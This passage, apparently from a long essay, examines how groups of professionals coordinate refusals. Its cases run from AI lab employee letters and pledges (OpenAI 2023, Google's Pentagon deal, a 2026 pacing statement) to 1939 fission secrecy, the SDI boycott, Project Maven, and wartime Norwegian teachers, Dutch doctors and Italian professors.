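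In exchange, everyone has to trust the intermediary, who holds a list that an employer or a government would want to see. Sealed signatures also can't encourage others to sign. An engineer who would join if she saw eight names can't see them, so the list may stall at eight. The private promises that Alex Turner collected from senior colleagues at Google worked like an informal escrow, but the trigger was Jeff Dean, so no number of other promises could activate it.

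Unions have long used a cruder version. In a strike ballot, members vote in secret and the union announces the total, so nobody is exposed by voting and everybody learns the result at the same moment. The union then names a date so that members stop work together, and it may pay them while they are out, which reduces what each stands to lose. A picket line makes it obvious who has gone back on the decision. The vote only partly commits members, because they sometimes vote yes to strengthen their negotiators, hoping never to walk out. What the law allows varies by country and by the purpose of the strike.

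### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. On Sunday Microsoft, the company's largest backer, offered jobs to Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. The staff's letter came out on Monday. City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* reported about 500 signers, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 out of 770, or 97 percent, by the end of the day.

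The signers partly hedged their threat. They wrote that they "may choose to resign", but Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) also quotes them as saying they would leave "imminently" unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They added that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees". The chief executive of Salesforce also publicly offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers.

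The three directors holding out were ready to find out whether the staff would really leave. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal. The staff did not get everything they wanted, since one of the three, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

Schelling's test is whether the signers would have preferred to leave once the board had said no. Microsoft's offer made leaving much safer, and it applied to each employee regardless of how many others accepted. Staying had also become less attractive. Fortune (2023) reported that employees had been about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and that the sale was almost certain to fail without Altman. But because of that sale, employees wanted Altman back at OpenAI with the sale intact, rather than to leave or to stay without him. A former employee later called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to a Business Insider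 report relayed by DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Wccftech, drawing on the same report, adds that most staff did not want to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign.

These are anonymous recollections from people who had already won, and they don't show how many would have left. The board also had to decide without knowing that number. If the directors rated giving in as a loss of 4 and losing most of the staff as a loss of 10, they should have given in once they thought a walkout more than 40 percent likely. They could easily have thought so even if many signers privately regarded the threat as a bluff, especially with investors and Microsoft also pushing for Altman's return.

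A refusal under government pressure is unlikely to go the same way. In 2023 the signers' pay and their stated principles both gave them reason to sign, their opponents were a handful of directors, and a rich company had offered to hire them all. An engineer who left Google in 2026 over the "any lawful use" term would have found that Microsoft, OpenAI and several other obvious employers had accepted similar terms. Google's management knew that her alternatives were much worse than those of the 2023 signers.

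### The 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons

The clearest advance promise by people in the labs is the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (Future of Life Institute, 2018). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, announced the pledge in Stockholm on 18 July 2018 with the backing of more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals. It now has 5,218 signatures. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Demis Hassabis, Jeff Dean and Elon Musk signed as individuals. The signers ask governments for laws against lethal autonomous weapons and promise that, in the absence of such laws, they will "neither participate in nor support" the weapons' development, manufacture, trade or use.

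This pledge goes beyond most open letters because the signers made a promise about their own conduct, under their own names, without waiting for others. But they named nobody to judge whether someone had broken it, attached no penalty, and did not define "support". In 2018, "supporting" autonomous weapons probably meant building parts for them. Eight years later, Google's deal with the Pentagon covered a general-purpose model and set no binding limit on weapons.

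On a narrow reading, the signers at Google have kept their promise, because selling a model under a contract that doesn't forbid a use is different from supporting that use. There is also no public evidence that the military has put Gemini into an autonomous weapon. Turner rejects this reading in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He argues that Google signed away its ability to object and is supplying the best AI it can build to a military that wants such weapons, and that people who stay to build the next version are supporting those weapons. He thinks a signer had three honest options: explain publicly how staying fits the pledge, renounce the pledge and say why, or quit.

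The narrow reading fits the pledge's wording but prohibits very little, since a signer could supply any army with anything as long as she wasn't told what it was for. Turner's reading is too broad. If working for a firm whose general-purpose product might end up in a weapon counts as support, the pledge would have barred its signers from much of the computer industry, and few signers are likely to have understood it that way in 2018. His demand for a public explanation is the most reasonable part of his case, because explaining takes little effort and doesn't depend on settling what "support" means. The demand applies equally to Musk, whose company SpaceX was among those that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

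Hassabis has given a reason to distrust any such promise. In a passage that Turner quotes from *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind, Hassabis says that people who write bright-line principles years in advance will "probably draw the lines in the wrong places". He concluded that it was better to earn trust inside Google and have a say when the hard cases came. By Turner's account, Hassabis reached this view only after Pichai had refused to give DeepMind a partly independent structure. Hassabis is right that the people who wrote the pledge did not foresee general-purpose models. But a commitment is supposed to limit adaptability. If signers may reinterpret the promise when keeping it becomes difficult, the Pentagon has no reason to take it into account beforehand. Turner adds that each unkept promise makes the next one less credible.

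Dean's departure in August 2026, which has no public link to the Pentagon deal, did not settle what the pledge required. According to Fortune (2026), he is co-founding Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a founding investor and will supply the computing power. Dean told the New York Times that a team outside a public company has room for decisions that aren't purely in its financial interest. His remark is compatible with discomfort over the deal, though taking Alphabet's money makes protest a less likely motive. Hassabis stepped down as head of DeepMind on the same day, and in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) a Google spokesperson says that the two moves were unconnected.

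Whatever Dean's motive, the departure could not have served as a threat, because it came more than three months after the contract and nobody had publicly warned that signing would cause it. The engineers who resigned and cited the deal gave the next company considering such a contract some evidence that it could lose staff, whereas an unexplained departure leaves the reason unclear.

### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

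On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement that required even less of its signers, who made no promises about their own conduct. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing development, but did not ask any company to slow down.

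The statement had 1,224 signers when thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a long and enthusiastic commentary, reviewed it the next day. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. The commentary reproduces a count of signers by company, with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers | Staff | Share |
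|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google share is probably too high, because the staff number appears to cover only DeepMind while the signers include people from elsewhere in Google. Anthropic's lead is hard to interpret, because its chief executive had signed, so employees risked little by signing too, and because the company attracts people who worry about the issue.

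thezvi defends the mild wording as a trade. The organisers wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", left out the worst possible outcomes, and asked only for preparation. A demand to be able to stop would, in his judgement, have lost a lot of signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, welcomed the statement but thought the price too high. He complained that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures while a signer meant the end of humanity.

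The signers' comments partly support him. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google researcher who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but signed because a planned approach would be better than a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, saw the statement's main value as shared awareness that coordination is needed. The statement roughly achieved that, by making it common knowledge that many senior people at rival labs wanted the option of slowing down. But nobody could infer from it who would use that option, or when.

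Wording alone cannot determine how many people sign. At OpenAI, 350 people signed in July, compared with 93 who signed the riskier February letter in its first days. At Google, the number fell from 573 to 199. The February organisers collected names across all of Google, about a decision its management was about to make, whereas the July effort seems to have focused on senior people. Google's staff may also have cared more about the Pentagon.

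The lab employees could have written a conditional pledge, promising to press for a slowdown at their own company once enough people at the others had promised the same. Such a pledge would have immediately run into the enforcement problem. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the labs want a neutral, government-backed body to check that they all slow down together. The signers were in effect asking Washington to provide the enforcement that a private pledge lacks. Employees who want to refuse the Pentagon cannot ask for the same help, because the government is the customer they would be refusing.

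## What happened when scientists and engineers refused weapons work together?

Scientists and engineers have tried before to hold one another to a joint refusal with no government to enforce it. In 1939 a group of physicists tried to keep a discovery from Hitler. In 1985 and 1986 thousands of academics turned down money for missile defence, and in 2018 Google employees pushed their company out of a drone contract. The 1939 plan is a severe test of coordination because it needed everyone to take part, although the physicists were not refusing to build a weapon and several of them later worked on the atomic bomb.

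### Fission secrecy, 1939 and 1940

#### What they withheld

In January 1939 physicists around the world heard that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently moved to New York, wanted to keep the relevant measurements secret from Germany without stopping the experiments. By the end of March he and his friends had a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, the journals would delay printing, and cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The journals' records would show who had made each discovery first, so nobody would lose credit by waiting.

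#### How they learned of each other's stance

Only two groups were then doing the key experiment, one at Columbia University, where Szilard and Enrico Fermi worked, and the other in Paris under Frédéric Joliot. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he wanted such matters "discussed privately among the physicists of England, France, and America". On 2 February he wrote to Joliot that he might send a cable about secrecy in a few weeks. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), pieced together what followed from letters, cables and interviews. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot without mentioning secrecy. When Szilard had raised the idea with him, Fermi had answered "Nuts!" Weeks passed without a cable, so the French assumed Szilard had given up, and in mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

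Support for the plan then grew fast, mostly without Joliot's knowledge. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold Columbia's papers. Two leading British physicists and a Washington group that had done related work promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but agreed to go along with it. But the cable that reached Paris at the end of March came from Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a friend of one of Joliot's collaborators. As far as the French knew, two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the plan. Weart thinks the French might have believed in it more if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

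George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist whom the group had asked to decide whether to publish its own papers, also did not know how many others had agreed. The organisers could hardly have used an open letter to tell everyone, because announcing the pact would have shown German physicists which measurements mattered.

#### What held or broke the coalition

Joliot's team replied around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had read that the Washington group's results were already in the American press. The news report was misleading because the neutrons seen in Washington came out seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this the next day and asked again. The French answered that Joliot's opinion was "to publish now".

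Accounts differ on why Joliot refused. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official 1945 US government history of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to the publication of a single letter. Weart's interviews and documents suggest that Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, that his team doubted everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, and that they feared losing the credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. In an oral history in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*, a member of the French team describes the two groups' relationship at the time as "collaboration by publication", because each built on the other's printed results. Weart's explanation is more convincing, because the French kept to their decision after Szilard had corrected the error about Washington.

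One refusal was enough to end the plan because the physicists were withholding information, and a paper in *Nature* can be read in Berlin as easily as in New York. The threshold number for keeping a secret is therefore everyone able to discover it, whereas in the example of the twenty engineers the project stops even if seven keep working. Suppose six laboratories can make a measurement, and each thinks every other one is 90 percent likely to keep quiet. The chance that all five others do so is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, barely above the 57 percent threshold probability of the two-lab game. If each is only 80 percent likely to keep quiet, the chance falls to 33 percent.

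Once one group publishes, the others lose credit by staying silent and protect nothing. Fermi made this argument as soon as he saw the first French paper. Szilard answered that the number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished. He added that if Columbia held out, Joliot would have to stop publishing too, because Columbia would know his results but he wouldn't know Columbia's. Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia published.

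Physicists tried again in 1940 to withhold their research from publication, and succeeded. The war had already stopped researchers in France, Britain and Germany from publishing, so the organisers mainly had to persuade Americans. Szilard held back a paper of his own and persuaded a graduate student to hold back his doctoral thesis. He also proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers, but the government committee he approached did almost nothing. Pegram, who had changed his mind, asked Fermi to keep secret his measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs. Fermi had lost his temper when Szilard first suggested this, but he complied.

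Then on 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists who had not noticed its connection with bombs. Scientists in America and Britain protested, and their anger helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin finish what Szilard had started. Breit, who ran a subcommittee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission. He circulated the sensitive ones to a few researchers and promised to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks he controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

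Breit's scheme relied on promises from a few editors instead of from every physicist. One journal already handled nearly all important American physics papers, so an author who disliked secrecy had few other places to publish. The fall of France also changed opinions. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the procedure six months earlier.

#### What changed

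Joliot's team published its estimate of the number of neutrons per fission on 22 April 1939. The paper prompted a leading British physicist to warn his government, and scientists in Germany wrote to two ministries about uranium. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

The effect of the 1940 censorship is harder to establish. German physicists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and tried to build a reactor with heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some later historians, including Mark Walker, argue that German army scientists understood that impurities had spoiled the carbon result and chose heavy water because pure carbon looked too expensive.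 If so, the Germans would have learned less from Fermi's paper than Weart supposes. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could produce the element later named plutonium. Turner had not realised that this was the easiest route to a bomb.

### The pledge against "Star Wars", 1985 and 1986

#### What they withheld

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars, was to develop weapons, many of them in space, to shoot down missiles. James Ionson, who ran the office that offered SDI money to universities, told researchers that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" and encourage Congress to be more generous, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* (1985).

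The academics who organised the pledge took him at his word. In the text reproduced by the American Physical Society, signers promise "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argue that a researcher who takes the money lends a university's name to a dubious programme when it needs prestige to win over Congress. They therefore withheld their reputations as well as their work. The historian Sarah Bridger points out in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (2011) that many of them ordinarily accepted other military funding.

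#### How they learned of each other's stance

David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, started their campaign in May 1985, Physics Today reported that July. John Kogut and Michael Weissman ran a similar drive at the University of Illinois. Organisers collected signatures department by department, so physicists could find out what their colleagues had decided. By the end of September, 53 of the 73 physics professors at Illinois had signed, according to Physics Today. In October, NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* reported that three-quarters of Princeton's physics faculty had signed too.

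The organisers then publicised the shares, which told a hesitant professor more than a national total would have.

| When | Signers | Leading physics departments | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1985 | | 54% of faculty at the top 14 | Bridger |
| May 1986 | 3,700 faculty, 2,800 graduate students | Majorities in 59 departments | Physics Today |
| Early 1988 | More than 7,000 in the US, over 12,000 worldwide | 57% of faculty at the top 20 | Science for the People |

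The campaign also produced a survey of people who had not chosen to speak up, which the lab employees of 2025 lacked. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, hired a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (1986) reports that 54 percent thought SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29 percent disagreed. The opposition in the departments was therefore real, but 77 percent favoured basic laboratory research on SDI. Many physicists evidently opposed the programme but accepted the kind of research that the pledge's signers refused to do.

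#### What held or broke the coalition

The pledge held mainly because signers risked little by keeping it. A professor who signed kept her job and could apply for other grants, and her promise did not depend on how many colleagues kept theirs. Most physicists also thought that a shield over the whole country was unlikely to work. The Nobel laureate Sheldon Glashow told Physics Today that colleagues found the idea more insulting to their scientific judgement than to their morals.

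Staff at industrial and national laboratories had little control over where their funding came from, and some could have kept such a pledge only by resigning. Instead, about 2,100 people from more than 130 laboratories signed an open letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Employees of AI companies are in much the same position, and the February 2026 signers also chose an open letter over a pledge to refuse work.

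Some academics objected to the boycott. Jack Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared the worries about SDI but urged "extreme caution" in restraining university research or putting pressure on colleagues. At Cornell, opponents of SDI dropped an early idea of banning the research from campus. A Cornell vice-president believed they had seen the danger of letting political views decide what colleagues could study. A rival group of about 90 scientists formed to support SDI. The Pentagon also let critics know they might lose other funding. Donald Hicks, a senior defence official, told senators he was not keen to fund people who openly rejected the department's aims, even for basic research.

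The campaign faded as its organisers tired. Wright said that most scientists "tend to fall back into equilibrium" and return to their research.

#### What changed

SDI found other people to do the work. Its funding to universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, in constant dollars, according to *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of the activist magazine Science for the People. Most of the work was done outside universities. Bridger lists General Motors, General Electric, Lockheed and the weapons laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos among the main contractors. An SDI official told Physics Today that the programme contained very little basic research and that only a small percentage of engineers and technical staff had signed the pledge. Ionson, who had set out to recruit the country's most brilliant minds, now said that "two second-rate scientists are as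 good as one first-rate one".

The pledge's effect on Congress is disputed. In October 1987 the SDI office told Science for the People that the boycott had had "absolutely no impact". A year earlier General James Abrahamson, who headed the programme, had complained that the signature campaign was "having a lot of impact" and that he would have liked many of the signers on his side. His remark is better evidence, because he had reason to play the pledge down. By October 1987 Congress was trying to cut about $2 billion from Reagan's 1988 request of $5.7 billion. A congressional aide thought the scientists had influenced this, but could not separate the boycott's effect from that of other events, such as an April 1987 American Physical Society study which concluded that researchers would need at least a decade just to learn whether beam weapons could work.

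Bridger calls the number of scientists who openly opposed SDI unprecedented, and the high point of a long change in how American scientists thought about their responsibilities. She notes that thousands of others took the contracts, including many who doubted that the system would work. *Scientists who Collaborate with the Military* (Hamblin, 2016), a review of her later book, summarises her explanation that scientists opposed SDI because they had justified their weapons work as a way to deter war, and SDI seemed to make nuclear war survivable. The country never built the shield Reagan described, but the programme's poor technical prospects and the end of the Cold War would probably have stopped it even without the pledge. The pledge most likely gave doubtful members of Congress another reason to vote for cuts but did little to slow the research.

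### Google and Project Maven, 2018

#### What they withheld

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to automatically find objects such as vehicles in drone footage, and Google began supplying machine-learning software for it that year. In spring 2018 employees wrote to Sundar Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Google answered that the software only flagged images for people to review and that the uses were "non-offensive".

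More than 4,000 employees eventually signed. Signing did not involve refusing work, but some employees went further. Gizmodo reported in May that about a dozen people were resigning over the contract. In June, Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in the cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a system from outside networks. Google needed it to compete for some classified contracts. Accounts differ on whether managers postponed the feature or reduced its scope.

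#### How they learned of each other's stance

Few Google employees knew about Maven until staff began arguing about it on internal message boards early in 2018. Gizmodo made it public in March. The employees' letter objecting to the contract circulated on Google's internal systems. It had about 3,100 signatures, including dozens from senior engineers, when the New York Times reported on it on 4 April. That month Google broadcast a debate about the contract to its staff, which let thousands of employees see that managers were taking the objection seriously. More than a thousand academics also signed a letter of support.

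Google's employees could therefore find one another through channels that the company itself ran, many of which it had closed by 2026.

#### What held or broke the coalition

On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. Gizmodo reported that she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) credits employees' protests with ending Google's part in Maven, and Greene's explanation supports this. But Google gave up little money. The contract was worth at least $15 million, although internal emails suggested it might grow to as much as $250 million a year. The company would probably have resisted longer if it had depended on the Pentagon for most of its business.

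The coalition weakened after it had won. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise the protest, left in 2019 after saying that Google had retaliated against her, which the company denied. That November Google fired four employees active in workplace organising, saying that they had broken its data-security rules. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people over sit-ins against its cloud contract with Israel. Google said that the protesters had disrupted its offices. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 44 American tech-worker organisers, reports that retaliation in the industry has become increasingly common. Google engineers deciding whether to speak up in 2025 had seen colleagues lose their jobs, which most of those facing the same decision in 2018 had not.

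#### What changed

A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which listed four kinds of AI the company would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. This fell short of the ban on all warfare technology that the employees had asked for. Still, in October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

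Maven continued without Google. Business Insider reported in 2019 that Palantir, a data-analysis company that works extensively with the military, had taken over much of the work. In February 2024 the software helped identify targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria, according to the chief technology officer of the US military's Central Command.

Google relaxed its restraint in stages. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose it, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, to share cloud work worth up to $9 billion. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Hassabis cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead its development. In the revised principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but does not rule out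 any kind of product. Google's classified deal with the Pentagon followed in April 2026.

The written limits lasted six years and eight months. Outsiders cannot be certain why they ended when they did. Manyika and Hassabis gave a geopolitical reason. Critics pointed to the new administration, which had taken office two weeks earlier, and to the growing value of defence contracts. Rivals had also opened up to military work before Google did. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta and Anthropic both opened their models to American defence agencies that November. By 2025, keeping the limits meant giving up more business than in 2018, and a smaller share of Google's staff had taken part in the Maven protest.

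The employees had won a contract decision and a company policy, and management could reverse both without asking anyone. Pi and colleagues found that successes were often partial or reversible in the 43 disputes over AI they studied. They advise campaigners to treat the period after a concession as a separate stage that needs sustained pressure. Google employees could, for example, have pressed for a rule that staff hear of any change to the principles before it takes effect, so that they could at least organise before the limits were gone. The protest had a longer effect on Google's reputation at the Pentagon, where some officials still cited Maven in March 2026 as a reason to doubt the company.

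## What happened when professions defied governments that could punish them?

Google's protesters in 2018 risked their jobs. In occupied Norway and the Netherlands, teachers and doctors risked prison camps if they refused to join Nazi-backed professional bodies, but most in both professions refused until the authorities gave way. In Fascist Italy, professors mainly risked dismissal if they refused an oath of loyalty, and almost all signed. The severity of the penalty evidently does not determine how many people refuse.

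### Norwegian teachers, 1942

In February 1942 Vidkun Quisling, who headed Norway's government under the German occupation, created a new teachers' union led by the chief of his party's storm troopers. His decree enrolled every teacher automatically. Teachers expected the union to make them teach Nazi ideology.

Norwegian teachers had resigned in large numbers from their old union when the Nazis tried to take it over in 1941, and had formed secret organisations. On 11 and 12 February 1942, resistance leaders met in Oslo. They concluded that if teachers accepted the new union, they would have no clear point at which to resist later. The leaders drafted a short statement for every teacher to send to the education department.

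*Tyranny Could Not Quell Them*, Sharp's 1958 pamphlet based largely on the memories of a teacher named Haakon Holmboe, describes how the teachers' statement spread. A friend asked Holmboe to meet him at a railway station, handed him a matchbox and caught his train. The matchbox contained the statement, which Holmboe passed on to teachers in his district without knowing who had written it. Each teacher was to copy it out, sign it and post it on 20 February. The statement ended with the words "I cannot regard myself as a member of the new teachers' organisation".

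The shared date meant nobody had to go first, and the shared text made it harder to pick out a ringleader. But teachers could not see one another's letters. The organisers considered posting each district's letters together, so that everyone would know who else had written, but rejected the idea. One nervous teacher in the mountains phoned Holmboe, on a line that was probably tapped, to check that the others were really going through with it. Holmboe said later that each teacher needed to feel sure "that others will do it too".

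Sharp estimates that between 8,000 and 10,000 of 12,000 teachers wrote letters. MacGregor Is History's *Lärarprotester 1942* (2026) estimates that about 90 percent of 14,000 did, but notes that the exact share is uncertain. Even the lowest estimate is two-thirds of the profession. Holmboe would have regarded 4,000 or 5,000 letters as a success.

The government accidentally made the refusal public. Newspapers had printed nothing about the letters, but on 25 February the education department closed the schools for a month "for lack of fuel". Norway is full of forests and the weather had turned mild, so people asked for the real reason. Parents also began sending protests. Sharp puts the number of parents' letters in the tens of thousands, while MacGregor Is History puts it between 200,000 and 300,000.

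The department threatened to take away the jobs, pay and pensions of teachers who had not complied by 15 March. Most teachers were already paying 2 percent of their income into a resistance fund, and other people now began contributing. Families of arrested teachers received an amount equal to the teacher's salary. Two percent of 9,000 incomes would cover only 180 salaries, and the police soon arrested far more teachers than that, so much of the money probably came from elsewhere. Holmboe received 20,000 kroner for his district and thought it came from the government in exile.

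From 20 March the police arrested between 1,000 and 1,100 teachers, all of them men. If 9,000 teachers sent refusal letters, the average refuser's chance of arrest was about one in eight. If only 1,000 had sent them, the police could have arrested them all. Each additional letter therefore reduced the danger to everyone else who had sent one.

At the Jørstadmoen camp, guards gave 687 teachers very little food and made them crawl through deep snow. The guards first questioned the men aged 55 to 59, apparently expecting them to break. Younger prisoners had told these men that nobody would hold it against them if they gave in, but all the older men refused. Eventually 32 of the 687 withdrew their protests. Outside, rumours spread that the Gestapo would shoot one prisoner in ten unless the teachers who were still free backed down. Holmboe's wife told a wavering colleague that the prisoners' wives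 did not want him to back down. When most schools reopened on 8 April, teachers told their classes that they rejected the new union.

The Germans shipped about 650 of the prisoners to Kirkenes, in the Arctic, where they unloaded supplies for the army. One died in an accident there, and another fell ill and died after his return. On 25 April the education department backed down and issued a circular declaring the union non-political, but the prisoners stayed at Kirkenes for months afterwards. In August the Germans offered to release about 150 sick men if they signed a declaration accepting membership, and the other prisoners advised them to sign. The rest came home by November without signing.

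MacGregor Is History attributes the retreat to a shortage of teachers. The arrests removed only about 8 percent of the profession, so the shortage alone probably does not explain it. But the remaining teachers had shown that the government would have to arrest most of them too. The union also mattered more to Quisling than to the Germans. Norwegian SciTech News' *When 1100 teachers defied Hitler — and won!* (2023) explains that the Germans had invaded to secure the coast and the route for Swedish iron ore. According to Sharp, Hitler later ordered Quisling to drop the wider plan to reorganise Norwegian society by profession.

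Hatred of the occupation does not explain the teachers' unity either, because other Norwegians cooperated. *Navigating troubled waters* (Hetland, Karcher and Simonsen, 2020) compares state institutions and finds that the police became a useful tool for the occupier while the teachers built a powerful resistance. Sharp notes that the Germans easily found labourers even for military construction. Holmboe doubted that the teachers could have won without feeling that the Allies were fighting the war for them.

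### Dutch doctors, 1941 to 1943

The German authorities in the Netherlands set up a Chamber of Physicians in 1941 and, like Quisling, made every doctor a member by decree. According to the Center for Holocaust and Genocide Education's *Julius de Clercq Zubli*, members would have had to follow Nazi guidelines on racial screening and stop treating Jews. Thousands of doctors signed a letter of protest that December.

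A secret network called Medisch Contact ("Medical Contact") told doctors how to respond at each stage. Almost all of them followed its advice, according to de Jong's *The German army or the Dutch authorities*. In 1942 the chamber sent every doctor a registration form. Almost all refused to fill it in or pay the fee, and early in 1943 the authorities fined a few of them 1,000 guilders each, roughly 10,000 in the money of de Jong's day.

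A lawyer then found a way out. The chamber's rules applied only to doctors entitled to practise, so a doctor could leave it by renouncing that right. A doctor who did this alone would only have lost his living. On 25 March 1943 more than 6,200 did it together, 97 percent of the country's doctors according to *March 25* (Bush, 2012). This complied with the regulation and left the country with almost no licensed doctors.

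Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands for Germany, had hundreds of doctors arrested. Time's *Medicine*, a wartime report, claims that there was almost no medical service for weeks. This is probably exaggerated, because some doctors kept treating patients in secret. One group of doctors arranged hiding places for colleagues wanted by the police.

The German authorities dropped the registration order because they feared epidemics. In return, doctors signed a statement that let the Germans save face. The Germans gave way on an administrative body, which protected the doctors' independence, but that year they continued the policy that mattered most to them, the deportation of Dutch Jews.

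### Italian professors, 1931

In 1931 Italy's Fascist government required university professors to swear loyalty to the king and "the Fascist regime", and to raise citizens devoted to country and regime. The education minister, Balbino Giuliano, announced that only 12 of more than 1,200 had refused. Signori (2021), in *La svolta del 1931 negli atenei italiani*, also includes professors who avoided the oath by retiring early, staying abroad or moving to a private university, and counts 23, still less than 2 percent.

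The low number of refusers suited the government. In *Gli undici erano decine*, Scarantino argues that the minister wanted to end a campaign by scholars abroad against the oath, and that a dozen refusers were few enough to mock but enough to make the other signatures look voluntary. Letting a professor retire on grounds of age or health also kept colleagues who were still deciding whether to sign from knowing why he had left.

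Private opposition was common. Luigi Gorini, then a young chemist, recalled that the first reaction was a unanimous "we will never do that", but that people then began to say that scientists should keep out of politics, or that worse men would take their places. Nobody circulated a text or set a date, and Giorgio Levi Della Vida, one of the twelve who refused, said that each had decided individually, with no common understanding.

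Professors also had good reason to expect their colleagues to sign, because people whom opponents of Fascism respected were advising it. The philosopher Benedetto Croce, who had written the best-known anti-Fascist manifesto, told professors to stay and teach the values of liberty. The underground Communist Party told its members to sign so that they could keep working inside the universities. Pope Pius XI had condemned the Fascist party's own oath, but Time's *Italy* reports that he said Catholic teachers could take this one, subject to the rights of God and the Church. Each piece of advice could be defended as a way for one person to do some good, but together they gave a wavering professor reason to expect that Catholics, liberals and Communists would all sign.

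In Norway, by contrast, the bishops of the state church resigned their official posts four days after the teachers posted their letters. On the same day, 150 university professors protested against the new youth movement.

*To Sign or Not to Sign* (Goodstein, 2018) follows two scientists who looked for a compromise. The anatomist Giuseppe Levi called the oath an "intolerable humiliation". He and the mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita exchanged letters and asked their universities whether they could swear while keeping their own political views. Giuliano assured Levi in person that the oath would not restrict his freedom of thought. The government was also prepared to take away Levi's passport, and he worried about his family's income. Both men signed at the end of November.

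Levi thought that the law would have failed if 50 more colleagues, about 4 percent of professors, had protested. Other opponents later put the number needed at a few hundred. Nobody can check these guesses, and Levi made his while explaining why he had signed. But the government would have had trouble replacing even a modest number. In 1931 the head of the Fascist student groups admitted to Mussolini that anti-Fascist professors were almost never the worst ones, and that some of their replacements had been disappointing.

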